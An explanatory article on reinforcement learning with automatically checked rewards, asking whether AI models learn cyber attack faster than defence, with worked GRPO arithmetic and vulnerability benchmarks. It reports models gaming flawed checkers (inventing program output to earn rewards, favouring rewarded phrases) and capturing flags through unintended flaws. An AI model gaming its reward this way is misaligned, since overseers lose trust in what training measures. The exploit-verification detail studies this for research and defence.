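# Are attacks easier to check than defences? Automatic rewards and the training of AI for cyber security

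## How models are trained on tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a checker, a program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Research papers often call the checker a verifier or an oracle.

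Cyber security has many tasks that suit this method. A program can confirm within seconds that a malicious input crashed a server. It is harder for a program to confirm that a repair is correct, or that a network is free of intruders. Some people argue that, because of this difference, RLVR will improve AI models faster at attack than at defence. Whether they are right depends partly on how the training works and how the checker's mistakes affect it.

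The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Earlier training of this kind mostly used a reward model, a second neural network that had learned from human ratings to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The Chinese company DeepSeek then popularised the method with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its rule-based checkers compared the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics, and ran the model's code against prepared tests in programming. During training, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first try to solving 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large training runs.

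### One step of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the training loop into four operations. First, the model makes a group of independent attempts at one task. The checker then scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Next, the procedure compares each score with the group's average. Finally, it slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

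The comparison within a group is the central idea of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm trained an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as that estimate and saves the expense. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

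The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives it as the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean.

Suppose the task is to find an input that crashes a program, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 4/16 = 0.25. The four successes are 0.75 above the average and the twelve failures are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²) ÷ 16) = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the 16 advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87 and each failure's −0.26, so each success changes the model more when successes are rare.

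Basic GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of an attempt. If a successful attempt included an hour of useless exploration, the update reinforces that exploration too. Only repeated updates over many groups of attempts separate the useful steps from the rest.

Now suppose that all 16 attempts fail. Every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all 16 pass. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards such groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of G attempts, all the scores agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to explain why very easy and very hard tasks waste computation. With 16 attempts, the probability of identical scores is about 1% at a success rate of 25% and about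 85% at a success rate of 1%. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found identical scores in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in one GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, and the share rose as training went on.

A perfect checker is not enough, because RLVR strengthens behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero however long training lasts. Learning is fastest when the model succeeds about half the time. A security task that no attempt solves gives no training signal, whether it involves attack or defence.

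### When the checker is wrong

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false accept passes a wrong result, and a false reject fails a right one. (Papers usually say false positive and false negative.) Let a be the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, and b the share of right attempts that it fails. A right attempt then scores 1 − b on average, and a wrong attempt scores a. The gap between them is

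(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

and this gap is what training has to work with. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, use it as their basic measure of signal. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, right attempts score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, a gap of 0.7. In the group of 16 with 4 right attempts, the checker would on average pass 3.6 of the right ones and 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones, so two in five of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. The average advantage of a right attempt falls from +1.73 to about +1.08, and that of a wrong attempt shrinks from −0.58 to about −0.36, so the update is weaker but still favours right attempts.

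False accepts distort the rewards in a single group more when success is rare. If 1 attempt in 100 is right and the checker wrongly passes 2% of the others, about two thirds of all rewards go to wrong attempts. The gap between the pass rates of right and wrong attempts is still 0.98, and the long-run average still favours right answers, but any one group may well push the model in the wrong direction.

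Rad and colleagues predicted from a mathematical model that training improves accuracy when the gap is positive, lets accuracy drift when the gap is zero and reduces accuracy when the gap is negative. They tested this by training a small language model on Python programming problems while randomly flipping the checker's results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

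| False accepts (a) | False rejects (b) | Gap (1 − a − b) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of the correct programs it wrote. But of the two runs with a gap of 0.3, the one whose checker accepted some incorrect programs did worse.

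Errors like these mostly slow learning because they are random. They do not depend on what the attempt contains, so the model cannot learn a habit that earns it more false accepts, and over many groups the errors largely average out. By the same analysis, a gap of 0.5 means about twice as many steps for the same progress. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in another programming experiment, in which they inverted all the test results of randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within one percentage point of the clean run, and with 30% within about two, although the uncertainty was wider than those differences. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. The tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed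 at 30% random flips, although the analysis predicts only slower learning for the resulting gap of 0.4. When the training budget is fixed, a model that learns more slowly may also never catch up.

Systematic errors, by contrast, depend on some property of the attempt, and the model can learn to produce that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the checker. In one run, the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

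The outcomes differed because of what the model wrote along with each word. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the model opened with it and then mostly worked the sum correctly. Once nearly every attempt passed, the reward did little to improve the model further. When the rewarded word was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, and training reinforced that habit until the model no longer did the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues also found that collapse can begin even when the initial rate of false accepts is very low, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the outcome.

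Systematic false rejects did less harm. When the checker failed every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. But a checker that fails every answer in a whole class of tasks is more harmful, because the model then gets no training signal from those tasks.

These were artificial errors on an easy task, but Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern with ordinary checkers. One model trained against an AI judge that favoured certain opening phrases, and it came to produce "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal test of success without doing the task. But a systematic false accept is only dangerous if the model can find it. In one study, incomplete tests for simple Python problems inflated the training score but left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

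Different checkers tend to make different errors. Rules that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance when the model writes "0.5" and the key has "1/2". Test suites for code mostly err by accepting faulty programs, because they try only some of the inputs a program may meet. This matters for defence because a test suite is an obvious way to check a software repair.

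### What makes a checker good for training

In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the score can rank solutions more finely than pass or fail. His "law" is the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. Engineers who run such training have a similar list, and a large recent training run illustrates the reason for each item.

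*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained two models on a mixture of coding, office, design and security tasks. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. If a human expert took an hour to check each attempt, each step would require about 25,000 working hours, so a checker must be fast and inexpensive to run as well as accurate. It must also give the same result when a check is repeated. For coding tasks with a reference solution, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times and required the same outcome each time. For security tasks, it rejected AI judges because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt.

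A good checker also has to work for many tasks, or the training tasks will vary too little. Xiaomi chose to train on reproducing known software flaws partly because OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source programs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples. The checker should be hard to fool, too. Before training on its coding tasks, Xiaomi had a separate AI agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, closed the loopholes the agent found, and repeated this until it found no more.

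More accurate checking often costs more. As a compromise, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where learning would have plateaued, using the perfect checker at one step in ten meant it was only delayed, but preventing collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. Wei's finer scores are also useful. On some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by quality ratings so that the model could still learn from a group of attempts that all passed.

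### The security tasks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as a password file or control of the machine. A proof of vulnerability is an input that only demonstrates the flaw, often by crashing the program. Testers commonly run the program with a sanitizer, a built-in tool that stops the program and reports an error when the program misuses memory or another resource. Organisers of practice targets often hide a flag in them, a secret string that an attacker can present to show that the break-in worked. A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's logs and alerts for intrusions.

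| Task | Who does it | What the model produces | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Attackers and defenders | A proof of vulnerability | The input makes a real flaw show itself |
| Exploit it | Attackers, and testers who imitate them | A working exploit | The attacker gains forbidden access or data |
| Patch it | Defenders | A change to the code | The flaw is gone and the program still does its job |
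| Show that none remain | Defenders | A proof or other evidence about the whole program | No possible input triggers a flaw |
| Detect an intruder | Defenders, often in a SOC | A judgement about logged events | Real intrusions raise an alarm and harmless events do not |

Security tasks made up 4% of the training mixture in *MiMo-V2.6*. In each, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must build an input that triggers it. The checker passes the input only if a sanitizer reports the right type of flaw in the right place. Xiaomi calls this a foundational skill for attack, though defenders use it too. Coding made up 68% of the mixture and included repairing ordinary bugs, which is close to patching, so the 4% share understates how much of the training is relevant to defence.

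## The argument that attack will be learned faster than defence

People who work in AI and security have made this argument mainly in essays, starting from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes many attempts to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and some proposals are harder to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's law links how easy a task is to check with how easy it is to train AI to do it. The law also includes the prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

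Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and models have solved most of them. But as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a claim similar to Wei's in November 2025, adding that skills nobody can check must come from imitation or carry over from other training (generalisation). In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy also says that models improved so much at coding partly because it is valuable to businesses, so the largest share of AI developers' staff works on it. Some of the progress that Wei credits to easy checking may therefore come from investment.

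Sergej Epp's *Winning the AI Cyber Race* applies the law to security. An attack has built-in yes-or-no checks, such as whether the attacker got a command line on the victim's machine, gained administrator rights or got the data out. Defenders, by contrast, work with alerts that are mostly false alarms, risk assessments with no agreed right answer and theories about past intrusions that take a long time to confirm. Epp concludes that defenders must build the kind of checkers that attackers already have.

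Epp's evidence is mixed. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the share of flaws that automated systems found rose from 37% to 77% in a year, and the share they patched rose from 25% to 61%. Epp presents this as part of a pattern in which offence is winning, but finding and patching flaws is defensive work, and patching improved about as much as finding. Epp also contrasts two AI tools for defenders. When Google's Sec-Gemini reconstructed intrusions from logs, about 12% of its findings were correct. Microsoft's Project Ire, which backs each claim with output from program-analysis tools, was right in 98% of the cases where it called a Windows driver malicious. Epp credits the program-analysis checks for the difference, but the two AI tools did different tasks, and the checks supported finished models rather than rewarding models in training.

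Hamidreza Saghir's *The verification asymmetry* (April 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. One working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists, but no number of examples can prove that a defender has caught every threat. Saghir infers that reinforcement learning suits attack better and that "offensive capability will improve faster". *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026), an analyst's report for the technology industry, goes further and calls the gap structural, arguing that better models alone will not give defenders an easy way to test whether they have succeeded.

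Three academic papers contain parts of the argument. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, write that practice networks suit reinforcement learning because an exploit either succeeds or fails. They also warn that labels in vulnerability-detection datasets are often wrong. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that defending a network is not naturally a single learning task and that its goals are hard to express as one number. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes defensive claims as "implicitly universal", while attack claims "need only be existential". Zhang is writing about the incentives of researchers who publish attacks on AI systems and defences for them, so the paper supports the logical distinction but does not cover training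 rewards.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models improve fastest at tasks whose results a program can check cheaply and accurately.
2. A program can check attackers' goals in that way.
3. A program cannot check defenders' goals in that way.
4. Therefore, training will improve models faster at attack than at defence.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that training in either attack or defence mostly improves skill in that area alone. If practice at attack improved models' defence just as much, easy checks on attack would speed up the learning of both.

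Even if models learn attack faster than defence, attackers will not necessarily gain on defenders, though many people infer that they will. The outcome also depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly organisations install patches. Saghir allows that defenders can run attack agents against their own systems, and leaves open whether this will stop the gap from widening. Other factors would favour attackers even if models learned both skills at the same speed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists several, including that an attacker needs only one success while a defender must guard against every threat, and that attackers can pick targets whose owners have not yet installed a patch.

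The essays also tend to treat three different ideas as one: that checking is easier than solving, that attackers need only one success while defenders need to cover every case, and that defenders often do not know the right answer.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Many people's intuition comes from NP, a class made up roughly of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much slower to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems with quick checks, so it is a poor guide to other problems. The post's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial to do, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

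Some commenters objected that whoever writes the program can also supply a proof that it stops, and that the checker can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. An exploit serves as its own easily checked proof, because running it shows that it works.

The reply was that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the check must cover every input the adversary might choose. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The other side answered that a real flaw is still easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Another commenter asked how far that helps, since finding and fixing flaws one by one never establishes that none remain.

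One participant suggested splitting the dispute into two claims: that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that finding a telling example is harder than confirming it. Both seem to be true in security. A vulnerability is hard to find but easy to confirm, and it is hard to confirm that there are none. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalises the contrast between finding true statements about a program and checking proposed ones. By a form of Rice's theorem, however, no algorithm can do even the checking for every program.

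Training requires only a quick and accurate check, even if checking is no easier than solving. A computer can add two 900-digit numbers as easily as it can check their sum, but developers could still use that check to reward a model. Wei points out that developers can also prepare the answer in advance, as with an answer key for a mathematics contest. A developer who plants a flaw in a program knows where it is, and can check at once whether a model has found it, however hard the search was.

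Attackers also have to make checks that take a lot of work. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), AI agents searching for vulnerabilities formed an average of 32 suspicions per run, began to test 24 of them and abandoned 63% of the tests they began. The checker used in training skips this work because it only runs the finished exploit, but the model still has to do it. If all the model's attempts run out of time before any test succeeds, it learns nothing from the task.

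### One way in and no way in

To write the difference between the two sides' goals in symbols, let A be the set of all possible attacks on a system, and let W(a) mean that attack a works.

The attacker's goal is existential:

∃a ∈ A: W(a)

In words, there is at least one attack that works.

The defender's goal is universal:

∀a ∈ A: ¬W(a)

In words, for every possible attack, that attack does not work.

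Each statement is the exact denial of the other, so a single working exploit proves the attacker's claim and refutes the defender's. A program can therefore detect a defender's failure as easily as an attacker's success, but defenders have no equally easy way to confirm their own success. Montenegro notes that attackers have the reverse problem, because a failed exploit does not prove that the system is safe.

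A developer can test a defence against a limited number of attacks and reward it if they all fail. Suppose a faulty defence still lets 1% of possible attacks through, and the developer picks the attacks at random. With 100 attacks, the chance that the faulty defence passes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 attacks, it is below 1%. Training can tolerate random errors at well above that rate.

But real attackers will look for the 1% that works rather than choose at random. The model in training may also learn to stop only the kinds of attack that the checker tries, which would turn random false accepts into systematic ones. So a sampled check can be good enough to improve a defence but still be a poor guide to whether it will stop real attackers.

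Some universal goals are easy to check. Saghir counts "this change passes the tests" as an existential claim, but strictly it is universal, since every test must pass. It is easy to check because the list of tests is short. A program can also search a complete map of a network's permitted connections to confirm that no route links two parts of the network. Universal goals become hard to check when there are too many cases to try and no proof that covers them all.

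### Answers that are missing or late

Some defensive tasks are hard to check even though they concern a single event rather than all possible attacks. A particular login either came from an intruder or did not, but the defender may not know which. Saghir gives the example of an AI agent that examines an alert and reports that all is well. If the agent has missed an attack, its report looks just like a correct one, and nobody can assign the right reward until the truth emerges, which may be months later, when stolen data goes on sale.

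Developers can supply the missing answers by staging the attacks themselves. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network in which the true source of every event was known, and used it to train a small language model to sort alerts. After first learning from labelled examples, the model wrongly dismissed 36% of the alerts from types of attack it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised that figure in all six training runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of learning from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%.

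So the simulator made the task checkable, but training on the check made the model worse at recognising new attacks. The result comes from one small model in one simulated network, and a different reward might have worked better. Saghir expects this kind of trouble. Saghir's objections include that a defender can learn only from attacks that the simulated attacker can make.

The reward signal can also fade as training succeeds. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that when a defender's reward depends on how often intruders compromise the network, a better defender has less to learn from because it suffers fewer compromises. The paper notes a similar effect for attackers. An attacker that keeps crashing its target spends more of its training time waiting for the target to restart.

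### Goals that do not fit the pattern

The argument depends on attack goals being easy to check and defence goals being hard to check, but there are exceptions on both sides.

| Goal | Side | Form | What the checker must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into this system | Attack | Existential | One working exploit |
| Block this exploit | Defence | A single case | The same exploit, run again |
| Keep every attacker out | Defence | Universal | All possible attacks |
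| Never be noticed | Attack | Universal | Every way a defender might notice |

Checking that a known exploit has been blocked is about as easy as checking the exploit itself, since it only requires running the exploit again to see whether it still works. But a model could pass this check by switching the program off, so a useful check must also confirm that the program still works for every legitimate use.

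Whether defence appears to be ahead can depend on how strictly its success is checked. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases and broke into a machine in 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their services running, or had to both keep them running and prevent every intrusion.

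Defenders have other goals that a program can check. Epp's list includes fake passwords that no honest user would ever try, digital signatures that show where a piece of software came from, and written rules such as "this storage folder must not be public". *Minerva* (2026) describes models trained with verifiable rewards on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. In one task, the model reads a rule for detecting suspicious activity and names the matching technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The checker compares the model's answer with the recorded one. This task is a clear exception to the claim that no defensive task is easy to check automatically, although classifying known techniques is a more limited task than catching an intruder.

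Rule-based checks also have a limit that a reader pointed out in a comment on Epp's essay. Many intruders use valid passwords and ordinary administrators' tools, so each of their actions is permitted. Their intent makes those actions an attack, and no rule about permitted actions can test intent.

On the attacking side, staying hidden is a universal goal. If D is the set of ways in which a defender might notice, and N(d) means that the defender notices in way d, the attacker needs

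∀d ∈ D: ¬N(d)

or in words, the defender does not notice in any way. The attacker may also learn the answer late, because a defender who has noticed an intruder may watch for a while before acting. How much this weakens the argument depends on the attacker. Zhuo and colleagues consider the view that attacks often require stealth and reliability, which would make AI less useful to attackers. They reply that a criminal who tries thousands of targets can profit from a low success rate. A spy who needs to stay inside one government network for a year has far less room for failure.

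### Evidence for and against each premise

A correlation between easy, accurate checking and fast improvement is weak evidence that the checking causes the improvement, because developers also invest most in valuable tasks, many of which are easy to check. Better evidence would come from training the same model, with the same amount of computation, on similar tasks whose checkers differ in accuracy or in the effort they require. The premise would be doubtful if models improved as quickly at tasks without good checkers, for instance through the generalisation that Karpathy describes.

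To support the premise that a program can check whether attackers have achieved their goals, a developer would need checkers that rarely make mistakes when judging whole attacks, including the steps after the break-in. Success at making programs crash is much narrower evidence. If checkers reward attacks that would fail against a defended network, or ignore stealth where attackers need it, the premise holds for only part of an attacker's work.

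The premise that defenders lack good checkers is the easiest to refute if it covers all defensive goals, and *Minerva* already refutes that broad version. A weaker version, that the most important defensive goals lack good checkers, is more plausible. The best evidence against it would be a model that trains on an automatic check for patching or detection and then does better on flaws or attacks unlike those it trained on. Canale's result is evidence for the weaker version, at least for sorting alerts.

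The prediction is that attack skill will grow faster than defence skill in models trained this way. Testing it requires equally strict measures of both, as the contests between AI agents showed, and evidence that the training caused the difference. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has also suggested that attack skill may be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, easy checks on exploits explain less of the progress in attack than the argument implies, and the same general progress should help models write patches.

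Evidence about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in practice has to come from real systems. Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Mosk compared their software with that of Chinese firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, while the number exploited did not change. In this case, a model with strong attack skills helped defenders, who had it first. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the resulting patches, and the result is little guide to what would happen if attackers had equal access.

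## How flags, crashes and exploits are scored

According to the argument, attackers' goals are easy to check because an attack either works or fails. To train a model, a developer needs a program that tests whether an attack worked, and the available tests differ in how much they prove. Some confirm only that the model submitted the right string or made a program crash. The most demanding tests confirm that the model's own code ran on the target.

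### A matching flag

The simplest checker compares the string the model submits with the flag hidden in the target. The comparison almost never goes wrong, but a match doesn't always prove that the model's attack worked, because the model could have got the flag another way. For example, if a practice target always uses the same flag, the model may have seen it in a published solution.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) designed the flags in *ExploitGym* to prevent this. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). Each target has a newly generated flag, which the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

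A matching flag proves that the model broke in, but it may have used a different flaw from the one in the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the rest were not captured through the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. In most of the other cases, the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it looked for a new flaw after rejecting the assigned one as unusable.

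Whether these are false accepts depends on the purpose of the task. An attacker who only wants to get in does not care which flaw was used, but it matters to a developer who wants to train a model on difficult flaws and to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. ExploitGym therefore adds a second check, in which an AI agent reads the record of each successful attempt and decides whether it used the intended flaw. In a test of two such judges on 58 attempts labelled by human experts, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

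The meaning of a captured flag also depends on the target's defences. ExploitGym's main results come from targets with standard protections switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The checker was just as accurate in both settings, but a model trained only with the protections off would earn rewards for many attacks that those protections stop.

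### Any crash

A sanitizer can replace the flag for flaws in how a program handles memory. The model submits an input, the checker runs the program on it, and the attempt passes if the sanitizer reports an error. This is quick and needs no secret. But a sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error, and it will usually miss a mistake in a program's logic or a weakness in its cryptography.

A more serious problem for training is that real programs contain many flaws. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a complex C or C++ program can have dozens of different crashes within a model's reach. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk to AI engineers, Brumley (2026) warns that if the checker accepts any of these crashes, a model can keep collecting the reward for the easiest flaw without learning to find the others. David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI officer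 of the security company Bugcrowd.

The training method described earlier shows why. Suppose a program has one obvious flaw and three obscure ones. In a group of 16 attempts, four crash the program through the obvious flaw, and the other twelve run out of time while investigating the obscure ones. The four get positive advantages and the twelve get negative ones, so training discourages the search for obscure flaws. Eventually all 16 attempts find the obvious flaw, and the model learns nothing more from the program.

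Developers cannot easily avoid this by building programs with a single flaw, because even carefully made contest programs have contained flaws their makers did not know about. They can instead name one flaw and check that the model triggered it, or ask for every flaw in the program and score the whole list.

### A supply of known flaws

To name a flaw, a developer first needs a known flaw and a version of the program that still contains it. Preparing these by hand is slow. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that took more than 3,600 hours of work to reproduce 368 flaws.

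OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, does much of this work automatically. It tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. When it finds a flaw, it saves the input that caused the crash and keeps rerunning it on newer versions until the crash stops. The saved record contains a task, a known solution and an approximate date for the fix. This is the source of Xiaomi's tens of thousands of confirmed cases, a number that no other security task could match. (The authors of another benchmark, CyberGym, give a lower figure of more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.)

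These records need cleaning before they can serve as training tasks. Mei and colleagues found errors in 1,518 of 10,440 records, or 14.5%. An earlier version of the paper, *ARVO* (2024), sorts the errors into three kinds: crashes that do not happen reliably, flaws recorded with the wrong fix, and flaws marked as fixed that still crash the latest version. Old software is also hard to rebuild, because the other software it depends on changes or disappears. Existing tools could reproduce only about 37% of the flaws. Mei and colleagues raised this to 81%, which gave them 6,138 flaws in 311 projects that other researchers can reproduce with a single command.

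### A crash that the fix removes

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, most of them taken from ARVO's collection. The model receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The checker runs this input on the program as it was just before and just after the official fix. The input passes if it causes a sanitizer error in the first version and none in the second.

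If the fix stops the crash, the input probably triggered the flaw that the developers fixed. This assumes that the fix was complete and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

GDAL, a program that converts map data between formats, had a flaw that took its maintainers three separate changes to fix. It passed damaged JPEG images to another piece of software without supplying all the error-handling functions it needed, and the program crashed when it tried to call a missing one. CyberGym originally treated the first change as the whole fix, and the AI agents then found an input that still crashed the program at the same place.

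The table compares the agents' input with the one OSS-Fuzz had saved. It also includes two invented inputs that trigger other flaws. The last column shows the result of Xiaomi's rule, which compares the type and location of the crash.

| Input | Crashes before the first change? | Crashes after it? | Before-and-after test | Type-and-place rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by OSS-Fuzz | Yes | No | Pass | Pass |
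| Found by the agents | Yes | Yes, at the same place | Fail, wrongly | Pass, if the error type also matches |
| Triggers another flaw that the change left alone | Yes | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Triggers another flaw that the change happened to remove | Yes | No | Pass, wrongly | Fail |

The agents' input demonstrates the right flaw, but the before-and-after test rejects it because the maintainers' first fix was incomplete. A model in training would score 0 for this correct answer. It would be rewarded only for inputs that the first fix happened to block, although it cannot know which those are.

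Across the evaluation, AI agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the supposedly fixed version. Some of these crashes came from other flaws, including nine that nobody had reported before. Wang, Shi and colleagues also identified 18 incomplete fixes and replaced each with a version in which the flaw was gone. These made up about 1.2% of the tasks, but there may be more, since an incomplete fix is found only if an agent produces an input that gets past it.

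### The right crash in the right place

Xiaomi rejected the before-and-after test because of both kinds of error in the table. Xiaomi's own rule takes the error's type and location from the sanitizer's report on the known crash. The type might be a heap buffer overflow, in which the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The location is the most recently called function that belongs to the project itself, among those running when the program crashed.

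If the report gives a heap buffer overflow in a function called read_header, an input passes only if it causes that same error in that same function. The checker only compares two pieces of text, so it is fast and always gives the same result for the same crash report. It does not use the fixed version, so incomplete or wrongly recorded fixes cannot affect it.

The sanitizer's report also supplies the task description, which tells the model the exact type of error and the function where it must occur. CyberGym instead used an AI model to write its descriptions from the notes that developers attached to their fixes. *MiMo-V2.6* criticises these descriptions as often too broad or wrong, but gives no error rate. Experts checked 150 of them and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. A description can pass that check and still be too vague for Xiaomi's rule, which requires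 an exact match.

Xiaomi's rule can still accept the wrong flaw, because it does not distinguish between two flaws of the same type in the same function. *MiMo-V2.6* does not report how often this happens.

Xiaomi rejected AI judges because their verdicts were inconsistent, whereas ExploitGym's judges agreed almost perfectly with human experts. ExploitGym is a benchmark, so it could handle difficult cases separately, and people settled the 19 of 313 attempts on which its two judges disagreed. Xiaomi's training run included roughly 1,000 attempts at security tasks per step, so settling disagreements by hand would quickly become impractical.

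The two projects also differ in what the model can do while it works. CyberGym lets an agent submit inputs, see the program's output and try again. *MiMo-V2.6* says that CyberGym withholds the compiled program. Xiaomi's model gets its own copy, which it can pause in a debugger to inspect the memory.

### Scoring a search for every flaw

Telling a model which flaw to trigger stops it from earning the reward with whichever crash is easiest, but also makes the task easier. Brumley objects to naming the function that contains the flaw, because the model may then need to read only that function instead of searching the whole program. Xiaomi's tasks, which name the function, train a model to trigger a known flaw but give it little practice at discovering new ones.

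Brumley's alternative is an audit, in which the model looks for every flaw in a program and submits an input to demonstrate each one. The task description does not say how many flaws there are, or whether there are any. The checker runs each input, discards those that don't cause a crash, and groups the rest by the functions that were running at the time of the crash, so that two inputs for the same flaw count once. If the model finds a real flaw that the evaluators did not know about, they add it to the list of known flaws.

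To get the score, Brumley multiplies precision (the share of the model's submissions that are valid) by recall (the share of the known flaws that it found). Brumley does not give a full formula, so the following example is one way of applying the idea.

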